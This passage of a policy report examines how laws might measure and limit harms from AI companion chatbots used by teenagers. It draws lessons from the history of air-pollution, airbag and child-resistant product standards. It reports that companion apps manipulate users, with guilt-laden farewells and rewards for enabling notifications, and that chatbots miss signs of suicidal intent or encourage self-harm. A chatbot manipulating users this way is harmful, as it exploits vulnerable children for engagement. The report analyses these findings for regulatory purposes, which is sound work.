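The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. *SAFE-Teen* ran about 900 conversations per chatbot under each set of instructions. If a chatbot had got through all 900 without failing, the formula would put its failure rate below about 1 in 300. But those conversations came from only 106 scenarios. If all versions of a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would be closer to that from 106 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 35. A company that generates 30,000 variations on a few scenarios learns much less than it would from 30,000 independent conversations.

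Much smaller tests are enough to measure more common failures. About 800 independent conversations would measure a failure rate of 25% to within three percentage points, and many current chatbots fail at least that often on some criteria. Tests require tens of thousands of conversations only for failures that are both rare and very serious.

### Counting manipulative features

An app can also manipulate a child through its buttons, notifications and prices, which conversation tests don't cover. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the design of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In each app, one researcher followed a script to create an account, explore the free features, then subscribe and cancel. The researcher also reopened the app after 4 hours and again after 25 hours. Two researchers then independently annotated most of each recording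 and compared their annotations.

Their 575 annotations include dark patterns, or designs that steer users against their own interests, in all five apps. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. When the researcher said they were leaving Nomi, the character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" Another 171 annotations marked human-like design, such as a Replika character's diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away.

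Dark pattern totals can't support a legal limit. In the two main categories, Replika had 50 dark patterns and Linky had 34, but Linky contained slot-machine games and by far the most erotic content. Annotators also have more to find in an app with more screens. The researchers disagreed about 12% of the dark patterns that didn't fit an existing category, often because they couldn't say when ordinary marketing became manipulation.

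Individual features are much easier to regulate. An inspector can see whether an app pays users to turn on notifications, so a legislature could ban that. A tester could say goodbye to a chatbot 1,000 times and count the replies that appeal to guilt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit that found manipulative farewells in five of six major companion apps. These tactics significantly increased engagement, so at least in this case there is some evidence linking a measurable output to an effect on users.

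### California's count of crisis referrals

From July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state will publish the figures.

Suppose an operator reports 100,000 referrals for 2026 and 150,000 for 2027. Its users may have become more distressed, it may have gained users, or its detection may have improved. If users sent 200,000 suicidal messages each year, an increase in the detection rate from 50% to 75% would explain the whole rise. Similarly, a fall could mean that users were doing better or that the detector was missing more suicidal messages.

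The law also counts notifications rather than people. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100 to the total.

SB 243 makes the count harder to interpret. The report may contain only the items listed in the law, which don't include the number of users. The law also doesn't separate children from adults, and Adam's Law left this reporting duty unchanged. Operators could publish user numbers elsewhere, but SB 243 doesn't require it.

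An earlier version of the bill would instead have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, with independent auditors checking compliance, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the second figure, too, it isn't obvious whether higher or lower is better, because clinicians often want a chatbot to ask a distressed teenager directly about suicide.

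California could make the referral count much more informative by also requiring the number of users in each age group and an annual test of the detector on a fixed set of messages. If the detector caught 80% of those messages in both years, a rise in referrals per user would more plausibly mean more distress. The count still wouldn't show whether the referrals helped. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None of them reported calling a crisis line, despite the chatbot's referrals.

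### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI seems not to have published a newer percentage. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the percentage had stayed the same, ChatGPT's growth alone would have raised the number of people to at least 1.35 million.

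OpenAI has also changed how it detects distress. Its *Helping people when they need it most* explains that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so the company was adjusting the thresholds that trigger protections. In 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had become better at recognising harmful intent within and across conversations. If OpenAI used the improved methods for a new estimate, the percentage could rise without any change in users' mental health.

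Because suicidal planning is rare among users, small detection errors have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of it. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would report about 2,350 people. If the company halved the false alarms, the reported number would fall by about a fifth, to 1,850, even if no user's condition had changed.

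The 0.15% also doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people may have been suicidal before they opened it, and the figure doesn't show how the chatbot replied. OpenAI's own tests do measure replies, and the score for handling mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between two versions of GPT-5, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. A law could in principle require a minimum score on such a test, but OpenAI warns in the same document that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

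### Studies of loneliness and dependence

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. This indirect link between initial use and well-being was small, with one standard deviation more initial use predicting well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

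People who used the chatbots more also spent less time with others in person, which could explain the lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced time with friends or people with little company turned to chatbots. Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out, and heavier users were less likely to return.

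Randomised trials are better at showing cause and effect, but they are short. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week trial with 981 participants in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. Participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation despite the trial's random assignment. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, people assigned a deliberately flattering assistant became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

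A smaller trial casts some doubt on the idea that companions are unusually addictive. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Researchers also lack a good way to measure dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that many researchers adapt questionnaires about social media or smartphone addiction, while others write their own. Some of these questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance. A student who can't finish an essay without a chatbot could get the same score as one who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it.

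Averages may hide the users most in need of protection. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, describes more loneliness among some heavy or emotionally expressive users and short-term relief among others. A chatbot that helped most teenagers slightly but badly harmed a few could meet a limit on average loneliness.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns children. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* reviewed 11 intervention and feasibility studies, some of which reported short-term improvements. But most of the AI tools it covered supported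 human care, so the results provide little evidence about companion apps that teenagers use alone. The Reddit posts analysed by Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a study of minors should ask about schoolwork and friendships, among other things.

### Why a suicide rate can't be the test

Suicide is the harm that legislators most want to prevent, but it is far too rare to judge a chatbot by. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users of one chatbot die by suicide each year, and a regulator wants to know whether a safer version reduces that rate by 20%, to 8 in 100,000. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of users needed in each group is approximately:

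*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.0001 and *p*₂ is 0.00008, so each group needs about 3.5 million users followed for a full year. Detecting a 20% increase, from 10 to 12 per 100,000, would take about 4.3 million per group. These figures assume the groups are otherwise identical, which is unlikely if users choose their own chatbot.

Very few operators have millions of users under 18. An operator with 100,000 would expect about 10 suicides a year among them at this rate, and chance alone could easily make the count as low as 4 or as high as 17. An annual limit on suicides would therefore punish some operators for bad luck and clear others that had made their users less safe.

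More common harms require smaller studies. If 5% of users harmed themselves each year, a study could detect a reduction to 4% with about 6,700 people per group. Loneliness is even more common, but chatbots' effects on it may be tiny. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the association Zhang and colleagues found, would take about 17,000 people per group. A government could fund studies this large to find out which chatbot behaviours cause harm, but it couldn't realistically require one from every operator after every update.

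### Measures that could carry a legal limit now

The best candidates are specific failures that operators control and that people can recognise in a transcript.

| Measure | Ready for a legal limit? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm, or explaining methods | Yes | People can check every reply that the grader flags |
| Romantic or sexual role-play with a child | Yes | Simple instructions already cut failures to 5% |
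| Missing an explicit statement of suicidal intent | Yes | A fixed set of messages gives a detection rate |
| Not suggesting support when distress emerges gradually | Yes, for a minimum standard | Some models already do this reliably |
| Emotional dependence and flattery | Not yet | Most replies fall between good and bad, and the effects on children are uncertain |
| Number of dark patterns | No | A ban on particular features is simpler |
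| Crisis referrals or share of suicidal users | No | Neither a rise nor a fall has a clear meaning |
| Loneliness or dependence among users | No | Researchers have few studies of children and no agreed measure of dependence |
| Suicide rate among users | No | It would take millions of users per group |

A state could require chatbots to suggest support in at least 90% of test conversations in which distress emerges gradually. In the study by Peart and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did so in 99% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 91%, while the other four models ranged from 31% to 71%. Before adopting the 90% threshold, the state should repeat the test with simulated children and on the apps that children use. The test should also include conversations with no signs of distress, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by suggesting support in every conversation.

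## Do fixed techniques freeze progress, and do strict targets force invention?

Critics of technique mandates predict lock-in, where companies keep using the technique a law names even after better ones exist. Supporters of strict outcome requirements predict technology-forcing, where a target that existing technology can't meet makes companies invent something new. No chatbot law is old enough to test either prediction, but the United States has regulated air pollution with both kinds of rule for decades.

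### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by the 1976 model year. The law did not name a device for meeting these limits, and no car then on sale could meet them.

According to *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels et al., 2020), senators chose the 1975 deadline largely to create pressure. The Nixon administration had proposed 1980, but Senator Thomas Eagleton wanted 1975. He wasn't sure the industry could manage it, but he thought work without a deadline would drift "into the 90's and the year 2000". Senator Howard Baker wanted the date in the statute itself so that companies couldn't lobby an official to extend it. Carmakers publicly called the limits unworkable, and Ford's Lee Iacocca warned of "irreparable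 damage to the American economy". But a General Motors technician privately told a Senate lawyer during one meeting that if Congress demanded a clean car, "we will build a clean car".

The carmakers missed the deadline. The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for a year, and five manufacturers applied, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). EPA head William Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits so tough that the carmakers were still angry, according to Time. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

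Manufacturers nevertheless began fitting catalytic converters in 1975, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. A version that also reduced nitrogen oxides followed in about 1980. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, cite an EPA estimate that achieving the full 90% reduction in emissions cost $746 per car.

The interim limits were a large part of the reason carmakers first installed converters, because 1975 cars had to meet them. A threat to stop the sale of nearly all new cars would have been hard to carry out. Ruckelshaus replaced it with a demand that companies could meet by installing converters, which they had resisted because they preferred to modify their engines.

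Patent records suggest that regulation drove invention in car emission controls. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, found 2,098 American patents on these controls from 1970 to 1998. Applications rose in the early 1970s, then fell and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when they rose again as California and Congress prepared stricter limits. The evidence is mainly this timing. When Lee and colleagues tested whether patents rose with the cost of complying, they found no significant link for emission controls, perhaps because low patenting in the 1980s weakened it.

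Lee, Veloso and colleagues found in *Forcing technological change* (2010) that component suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers took the lead only later. A regulator who had asked only carmakers what was possible would have missed much of the relevant expertise.

### Why airbags took longer

The same companies faced a second technology-forcing rule at about the same time, and it worked much less well. In 1970, the federal car safety agency required protection that worked without any action by the occupants, starting with the front seats in July 1973. The agency judged compliance by a measured result, the injury to a dummy in a 30 mph crash, though officials made clear that they had airbags in mind. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then withdrew the airbags. In 1988, Chrysler became the first company to make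 them standard in all its domestic cars.

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) attributes much of the difference to how the two agencies implemented their rules. Gerard and Lave had argued in earlier work, summarised by Lee and colleagues, that the safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA depended on Congress for long delays. A carmaker deciding in 1971 whether to spend money on airbags could reasonably hope that the deadline would be postponed.

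General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the Act, according to Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*.

Lee and colleagues think this explanation understates the role of the technology, since airbags needed close cooperation between carmakers and suppliers. They also found that airbag patents rose with regulatory pressure. Customers mattered too, because few people in 1975 would pay for an airbag. Credibility probably explains part of the difference, but a comparison of two technologies can't show how much.

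Regulators trying to force invention have sometimes asked for too much. In the 1990s, California required carmakers to sell zero-emission cars, but it had to revise the rule repeatedly because the technology wasn't ready. Lee and colleagues still credit the rule with encouraging hybrids. The federal safety agency largely stopped trying to force new technology after heavy defeats in court. When it returned to writing rules, it mostly required wider use of technology that already existed, according to Mashaw and Harfst.

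### Scrubbers on plants that burned clean coal

The regulation of sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants is a better test of lock-in, because Congress changed the type of rule twice while the pollutant and the industry stayed the same.

In 1971 the EPA limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in their fuel. A plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, cleaning its coal beforehand or installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust.

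The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act and the EPA's 1979 rule took away most of this choice. New plants now also had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release, or 70% if their final emissions were very low. For example, a plant burning coal that would release 8 pounds untreated could comply by removing 90% and releasing 0.8 pounds. A plant whose coal would release only 0.8 pounds untreated still had to remove 70% of that. Power companies could therefore no longer avoid a scrubber by switching to cleaner coal. The purpose was to protect the jobs of miners in high-sulphur coal states, according to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001).

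This was formally a performance standard because it set a percentage and named no equipment, but only scrubbers could reach that percentage, so it effectively mandated a technique. A legislature can make the same mistake with chatbots by setting a numerical target that only one company's design can meet.

The rule had two side effects that critics of technique mandates would expect. Inventors had been filing more and more patents for cleaning coal before it burned, a cheap method that removed less than 30% of the sulphur. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that these patents fell steeply after 1979 and did not recover even when cleaned coal became useful again in the 1990s. The rule also gave companies a reason to keep old plants running, because it applied only to new or substantially modified ones.

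In 1990 Congress replaced the percentage requirement with a permit market. Each covered plant needed one permit for every ton it emitted and could sell unused permits. In 1995 power companies achieved about 45% of their reductions with scrubbers and the rest by changing fuels. The programme saved money compared with conventional regulation, but less than economists had expected, partly because some plants bought expensive scrubbers when cheaper options existed, according to Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022).

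### Cheaper scrubbers or better ones

Popp agrees with Taylor and colleagues that most of the inventing happened before 1990, under the older rules, but they disagree about what those inventions achieved.

Taylor and colleagues found at most four relevant patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. The timing of new laws explained 39% of the yearly variation in patents, while government research spending explained 4%. However, the researchers had to judge when each law's influence began and ended, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. The cost of building a scrubber halved over about twenty years, and by 1989 the best removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history doesn't show that permit trading is better at producing inventions than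 traditional regulation.

Popp looked at the scrubbers that companies actually installed.

| | Under the 1979 rule | From 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers in the data | 41 | 26 |
| Designed to remove exactly 90% | 44% | 12% |
| Designed to remove 95% or more | 17% | 73% |
| Effect of a typical year's patents on removal, four years later | Almost none | Up 1.6 percentage points |

Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run. A typical patent saved each plant about $4,000 a year. But a company gained nothing by removing more pollution than the law required, so inventors had little reason to work on better removal.

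Permit trading changed the incentive by rewarding plants for cutting emissions further. Suppose a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. A scrubber that removes 95% instead of 90% frees 5,000 permits, worth $500,000 a year at $100 each, roughly the price in the mid-1990s.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Strict rules in the 1970s created a market for scrubbers, which made them reliable and cheap. Scrubbers that removed 95% existed by the late 1980s, but most plants under the 1979 rule had no reason to buy one. Under this lock-in, inventors kept working, but mostly on making the required result cheaper. Popp's evidence is limited because 26 scrubbers is a small group, and the plants that chose a scrubber in the 1990s may also have been those with the most to gain from a very good one.

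A rule's strictness seems to matter more than its precise form in getting inventors started. Research by Hounshell and others found that controls for nitrogen oxides from power plants developed in Japan, Germany and the United States only after those countries adopted strict regulations. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, reviewed ten cases and concluded that relatively strict rules appear necessary for the more ambitious kinds of innovation. Researchers may be drawn to cases with notable results, so this evidence probably overstates how well strict rules force invention.

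A lenient rule may have no effect. *Technological Change and the Environment* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2000) reviews a comparison of insulation in new American homes built between 1979 and 1988. State building codes had no discernible effect, but energy prices and the cost of insulation did. A code that requires what most builders already do does little to force invention or freeze progress. Many chatbot notice rules are similar, because the notices tell users something nearly all of them already know.

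### Could a strict target force safer chatbots?

The car and power plant cases suggest that strict targets force invention only if the target is measurable and firms are able to invent, expect to be penalized for missing it, and have enough time. Chatbots meet some of these conditions better than others.

An inspector could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile on a fixed driving test, although Volkswagen later cheated on such tests. Test conversations could similarly be used to measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm or misses a plain statement of suicidal intent. They can't yet be used to set a target for emotional dependence, because there is no agreement on what to count.

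OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have ample money and expertise to invent ways of meeting a strict target. A small companion app may rent its model from one of them and have no way to retrain it. The history of the catalytic converter suggests that a small operator could still meet the target by buying a filter or a safer model from a supplier, much as carmakers bought catalysts.

Some failures can be fixed without invention. Claude Opus 5 already handles gradual signs of distress far better than most of the models Peart and colleagues tested. A law that required other chatbots to come close to it would mostly spread existing methods, as the car safety agency now does. Forcing invention is more relevant to failures the whole industry shares, such as mishandling indirect signs of suicide risk, which happened about half the time in *SAFE-Teen*. Limiting that failure to 10% would require new methods.

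The penalties in Adam's Law grow with the number of children affected, so they would be a serious threat to any operator with many young users. They are a weaker threat to a company that is nearly insolvent or based abroad.

The bigger difference from cars is that chatbot companies can avoid a strict rule about minors by excluding minors, as Character.AI did in Australia. General Motors couldn't stop selling cars to avoid the Clean Air Act. If a target is too hard to meet, excluding minors will often be cheaper than research. Some legislators would welcome that result, but it wouldn't make chatbots safer for teenagers who get past the age check.

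A state could make invention more attractive by setting an interim limit, as Ruckelshaus did. It might allow a 40% failure rate on indirect signs of suicide risk in the first year, 25% in the second and 10% in the fourth. Operators would then have an achievable target each year, and the regulator could realistically punish those that missed it.

Carmakers officially had five years to meet their target, and in practice they had about ten. A chatbot operator needs much less time, because it can rewrite its chatbot's instructions in a day and release a new model within months. The more serious problem is that a number in a statute can quickly become outdated. OpenAI's own score for handling mental health conversations more than tripled between two versions of GPT-5. If a law had set the pass mark halfway between the two scores, the earlier version would have failed and the later one would have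 passed easily. The 90% requirement for scrubbers fell behind the best equipment within about ten years, and a fixed pass mark for chatbots could become outdated within one.

Once most chatbots meet a fixed limit, it also stops rewarding improvement, as the scrubber rule did. Charging operators a fee for each failure found in testing would maintain the incentive, as permit prices did for sulphur dioxide. Few legislators would want to defend setting a fee for harmful replies to children, so publishing each operator's failure rate is more realistic, though it is a weaker incentive.

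### Which current provisions could freeze chatbot safety?

A requirement to add a safeguard usually leaves room for better ones. An operator that must show a crisis line number can still build a chatbot that helps a frightened teenager call it. A rule that prohibits a whole approach is more dangerous because it can end research on it, as the 1979 rule seems to have done with coal cleaning. The ratings below are judgements based on this difference.

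| Provision | What it could hold back | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| New York's twelve-hour limit on using health or personal information | Memory that recognises distress building up over several days | High |
| California's one-hour and two-hour limits | Chatbots that end a conversation at a sensible point or encourage a child to see friends | High, unless parents change the settings |
| California's memory default | The same uses of memory as in New York, but with exceptions for safety and for older teenagers | Moderate |
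| A notice every three hours | Notices with better timing or more useful information | Moderate |
| Crisis-line referral | Very little | Low |
| Colorado's "technically feasible" measures against explicit sexual content | Very little, since the standard rises as filters improve | Low |

New York's memory limit is the closest parallel to the scrubber rule. Suppose a company develops a memory system that ignores what a child confides about romance but detects when she has mentioned skipping meals three times in a week. The company couldn't use it for minors in New York, however well it performed in trials. If operators prefer to sell one version nationwide, the law could discourage research on such systems well beyond the state.

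Under California's time limits, a company that must cut a child off after an hour has a reason to make the cut-off cheap and unobtrusive. The less obvious risk is that it has no legal reason to find out whether ending conversations differently would leave children better rested or less attached. This resembles the 1980s, when inventors made 90% removal cheaper.

Fixing a technique in law does little harm if the technique works well and nothing better is likely, and it saves everyone the work of revisiting it. That may be true of banning notifications at night. It is probably unwise for memory, where there is little evidence that the current rules help and the technology is changing fast.

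### Keeping a rule up to date

**Equivalency clauses**, which accept another method with comparable results, would suit New York's memory limit. The state could keep twelve hours as the default but allow a chatbot longer memory if an independent test shows that it recognises gradual distress more often with memory than without it, and is no more likely to simulate a romance. Such a clause requires a measured result, so a legislature can't use it while saying that outcomes are impossible to measure. It also favours large companies, which can afford the tests, unless the state pays for them or lets small operators rely on a supplier's result.

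An innovation waiver, which Ashford and colleagues discussed with EPA officials, gives a company temporary relief from a rule while it develops a promising alternative. For chatbots, that would mean trying an unproven safeguard on children, so a state would want a small trial, parental consent and an early end date.

**Sunset dates** make a provision expire unless the legislature renews it. California could let its two-hour limit lapse in 2030 unless a study found that it helped children sleep or see their friends. But a deadlocked legislature could let a useful protection disappear, so a sunset suits an individual technique, such as a time limit, much better than the basic duty to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm.

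**Delegated rulemaking** leaves the details to an agency, which can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. New York's attorney general can add companionship features to the state's list of twelve, but can't use that power to remove one that turns out to be harmless. Colorado's attorney general can explain what counts as a reasonable measure and could revise the explanation as filters improve.

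Regular reviews help only if the agency can act on what it finds. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to review its standards for new plants every four years, yet the scrubber requirement lasted until Congress repealed it in 1990. Congress had written the percentage reduction requirement into the statute, so the agency couldn't drop it. Taylor and colleagues suggest revisiting standards about every five years. That would be far too slow for chatbots, and an annual review of the test and the pass mark seems more sensible.

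Reviews can also backfire. Popp mentions the ratchet effect, in which regulators tighten a standard whenever companies improve, so companies may avoid improving or hide their improvements. A published schedule of future limits would reduce this problem, because an operator that beat the schedule wouldn't cause the next limit to take effect sooner.

All of these devices make a rule easier to change, which can weaken the threat behind it. Carlson and Burtraw, in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, argue that climate policies need to be both durable and adaptable, and chatbot laws face the same tension. Carmakers may have waited because the car safety agency could move its own deadline. Baker's solution was to take away the agency's power to change the date. A chatbot law could do the same by specifying the harm to be reduced, the deadline and the penalty in the statute. The agency could still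 approve new techniques, update the test conversations and tighten the limit, but only the legislature could postpone the deadline.

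## What happens when the legal test stands in for safety?

When a law requires a result but leaves the design to companies, someone has to write a test for that result, and companies then design their products to pass it. American regulators have worked this way with household products since the 1970s. Their tests for pill bottles and cigarette lighters made children safer. Sofas and airbags also passed their tests, but the designs that passed caused harm that the tests didn't cover.

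### Pill bottles

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 allows regulators to require packaging that children under five find hard to open and ordinary adults don't. The procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) uses children aged 42 to 51 months. At their nursery school or another familiar place, a tester gives two children identical packages and asks them to open the packages. The children can bang the package, pry at it and watch each other. After five minutes, the tester shows them how it opens, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes.

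A package passes the children's test if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still haven't opened it by the end, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. In a separate panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70, at least 90% must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute.

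The children's test starts with 50 children. A package meets the ten-minute limit if five or fewer children open it over the full ten minutes, and fails if 15 or more do. If the number falls in between, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. A package that 20% of all children could open would meet the limit in the first round only about 5% of the time, while one that 5% could open would meet it 96% of the time. A chatbot test could also use fewer conversations by running the largest samples only on borderline products.

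Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in *JAMA* in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut young children's death rate from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. In 2002 he estimated a 34% reduction for aspirin, or about 90 fewer deaths from 1973 to 1990.

The economist Kip Viscusi was much less favourable in the 1980s, finding that the 1972 rule on aspirin caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings. He also found that the trend in children swallowing painkillers generally had shifted upwards. He argued that parents had become careless, either because they thought the bottles were childproof or because they left awkward caps off.

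Both could be right, since many poisonings aren't fatal. Rodgers was assessing his own agency's rule, but he had many more years of data and adjusted for how much medicine people consumed, so his study is better evidence on whether the caps saved lives. Viscusi's argument is more useful as a warning about how people behave around a safety device.

CPSC found some support for that warning. According to its *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), 313 of about 3,000 consumers surveyed had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42% of those 313 said they did so because the cap was hard to use. In a study of about 2,000 children who had swallowed medicines, 18% of the reclosable containers had caps that were already off or loose.

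The test itself was part of the problem. The original adult panel was aged 18 to 45, had five minutes, and had to manage the package only once, so designs that many grandparents couldn't manage could pass. Correcting the panel's age took 15 years. CPSC began revising the test in January 1983, settled on the older panel in July 1995, and gave manufacturers until January 1998 to comply.

A better adult test can't stop parents from overestimating how well a child-resistant cap protects children, and it doesn't affect medicines sold without one. The law lets people ask for ordinary packaging, and in another study that CPSC cites, 40% of the medicines that children swallowed had not come in child-resistant packaging.

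### Cigarette lighters

In the late 1980s, American children under five playing with lighters started about 5,900 home fires a year, which killed 170 people annually, according to *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002). Since July 1994, the CPSC has required that at least 85% of a panel of children, the same age as those in the packaging test, be unable to operate a disposable lighter. The test lighters contain no fuel and give a sound or a visible signal instead of a flame, so testers can safely watch children try to light them.

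Smith and colleagues, who also worked for CPSC, compared fires before and after the standard. Children under five started 71% of the lighter-play fires in 1985–87 and 48% in 1997–99. After adjusting for population, fires started by children under five fell 58% relative to those started by older children. Comparing the two age groups removes the effect of anything that reduced lighter fires among children of all ages, such as a decline in smoking. They estimate that the standard prevented about 100 deaths in 1998.

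Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, found a similar result in hospital records from 1990 to 2019. Using adults as the comparison group, they found that the standard cut lighter injuries among children under five by 71%. It also seems to have cut injuries among 5- to 17-year-olds by 38%. If so, Smith and colleagues probably underestimated the benefit, because their comparison group had become safer too.

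Parents relaxed about lighters as well. In a 1990 field study funded by the manufacturer BIC, Viscusi and a colleague placed child-resistant lighters in 200 homes, and parents' concern about lighter safety fell by 37%. But 38% of the children could work an ordinary lighter and only 5% could work the child-resistant one, so the mechanism reduced the risk by more than the lost caution increased it.

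The official findings behind the standard, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), include a prediction that some adults would switch to matches because the new lighters were harder to use. It remains uncertain whether this led to more fires started by children with matches, because both evaluations counted only harm from lighters.

### Foam that had to resist a flame

California's Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117) grew out of regulations issued in October 1975. The California Bureau of Household Goods and Services describes it as a performance standard that prescribed no material or manufacturing method. It tested a sofa's filling and cover fabric separately, with an open flame and a smouldering cigarette. The open-flame test had the largest effect on what people bought. Foam had to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds, and manufacturers passed by adding flame-retardant chemicals. According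 to a 2012 California State Assembly memo, most national manufacturers were increasingly applying the standard to furniture sold across North America.

Earthjustice's *Calif. Ends Rule That Poisoned Us with Flame Retardants* argues that the test addressed the wrong kind of fire, because most furniture fires start with a smouldering cigarette. The test was also wrong to focus on the foam. Green Science Policy Institute's *Flame Retardants in Furniture* explains that in a real fire the cover catches first, and by the time the flames reach the foam they are large enough to ignite it with or without flame retardants. These chemicals also escaped into household dust and accumulated in people's bodies, which the test did not measure.

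In 2013 California replaced its open-flame test for furniture with a smoulder test that manufacturers could pass without flame retardants (Biomonitoring California, 2026). Silent Spring Institute's *Toxic flame retardants in people’s bodies drop after replacing old furniture* (2025) reports that people who replaced foam furniture made before 2014 could halve the levels of certain flame retardants in their bodies in just over a year.

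*How is California lowering furniture fire safety*, from the Vinyl Institute, a plastics industry trade group, argues that dropping the old open-flame test made furniture less safe, and it disputes the evidence on toxicity. Both campaigners and industry have a stake in the outcome. A count of deaths in sofa fires before and after the change, like the one for lighters, would be better evidence than either side's account of how foam burns. Even if the old test saved lives, the chemical exposure it caused was a real drawback, and California took 38 years to change it.

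### Airbags designed for an unbelted man

A federal rule requiring cars to protect people automatically in a crash eventually led to airbags in every new car. To certify a car, the manufacturer crashed it into a wall at up to 30 mph with dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. The car had to protect them even without seat belts. Testing without belts was realistic in 1984, when only about one in seven Americans wore one, but by the mid-1990s most people did.

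An unbelted man flies forward so fast in such a crash that the bag has to inflate in about a twentieth of a second to catch him. Even in a minor crash, a bag that powerful could kill a child leaning forward or a baby in a rear-facing seat. The agency attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the victims were children and infants, but they also included short drivers who sat close to the wheel. Nearly 90% of the deaths occurred in vehicles made before the 1998 model year.

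In March 1997 the agency temporarily allowed a gentler test, and carmakers reduced the force of the bags in their 1998 models. A permanent rule in May 2000 added dummies that represent a small woman and children aged one, three and six. Carmakers phased in the new designs mainly between the 2004 and 2006 models. A car can now pass the child tests by switching the bag off when a child is in the seat, or by inflating it gently.

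The agency estimates that front airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, so the original rule did far more good than harm. But it also led to the deaths of children whom a test with smaller dummies could have protected.

### A saw test that one company could pass

In 2017, American emergency departments treated about 26,500 injuries from contact with table saw blades, including 2,800 amputations, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). SawStop sells saws that stop the blade within milliseconds when a finger touches it. In 2003, people associated with the company asked CPSC to require this kind of protection.

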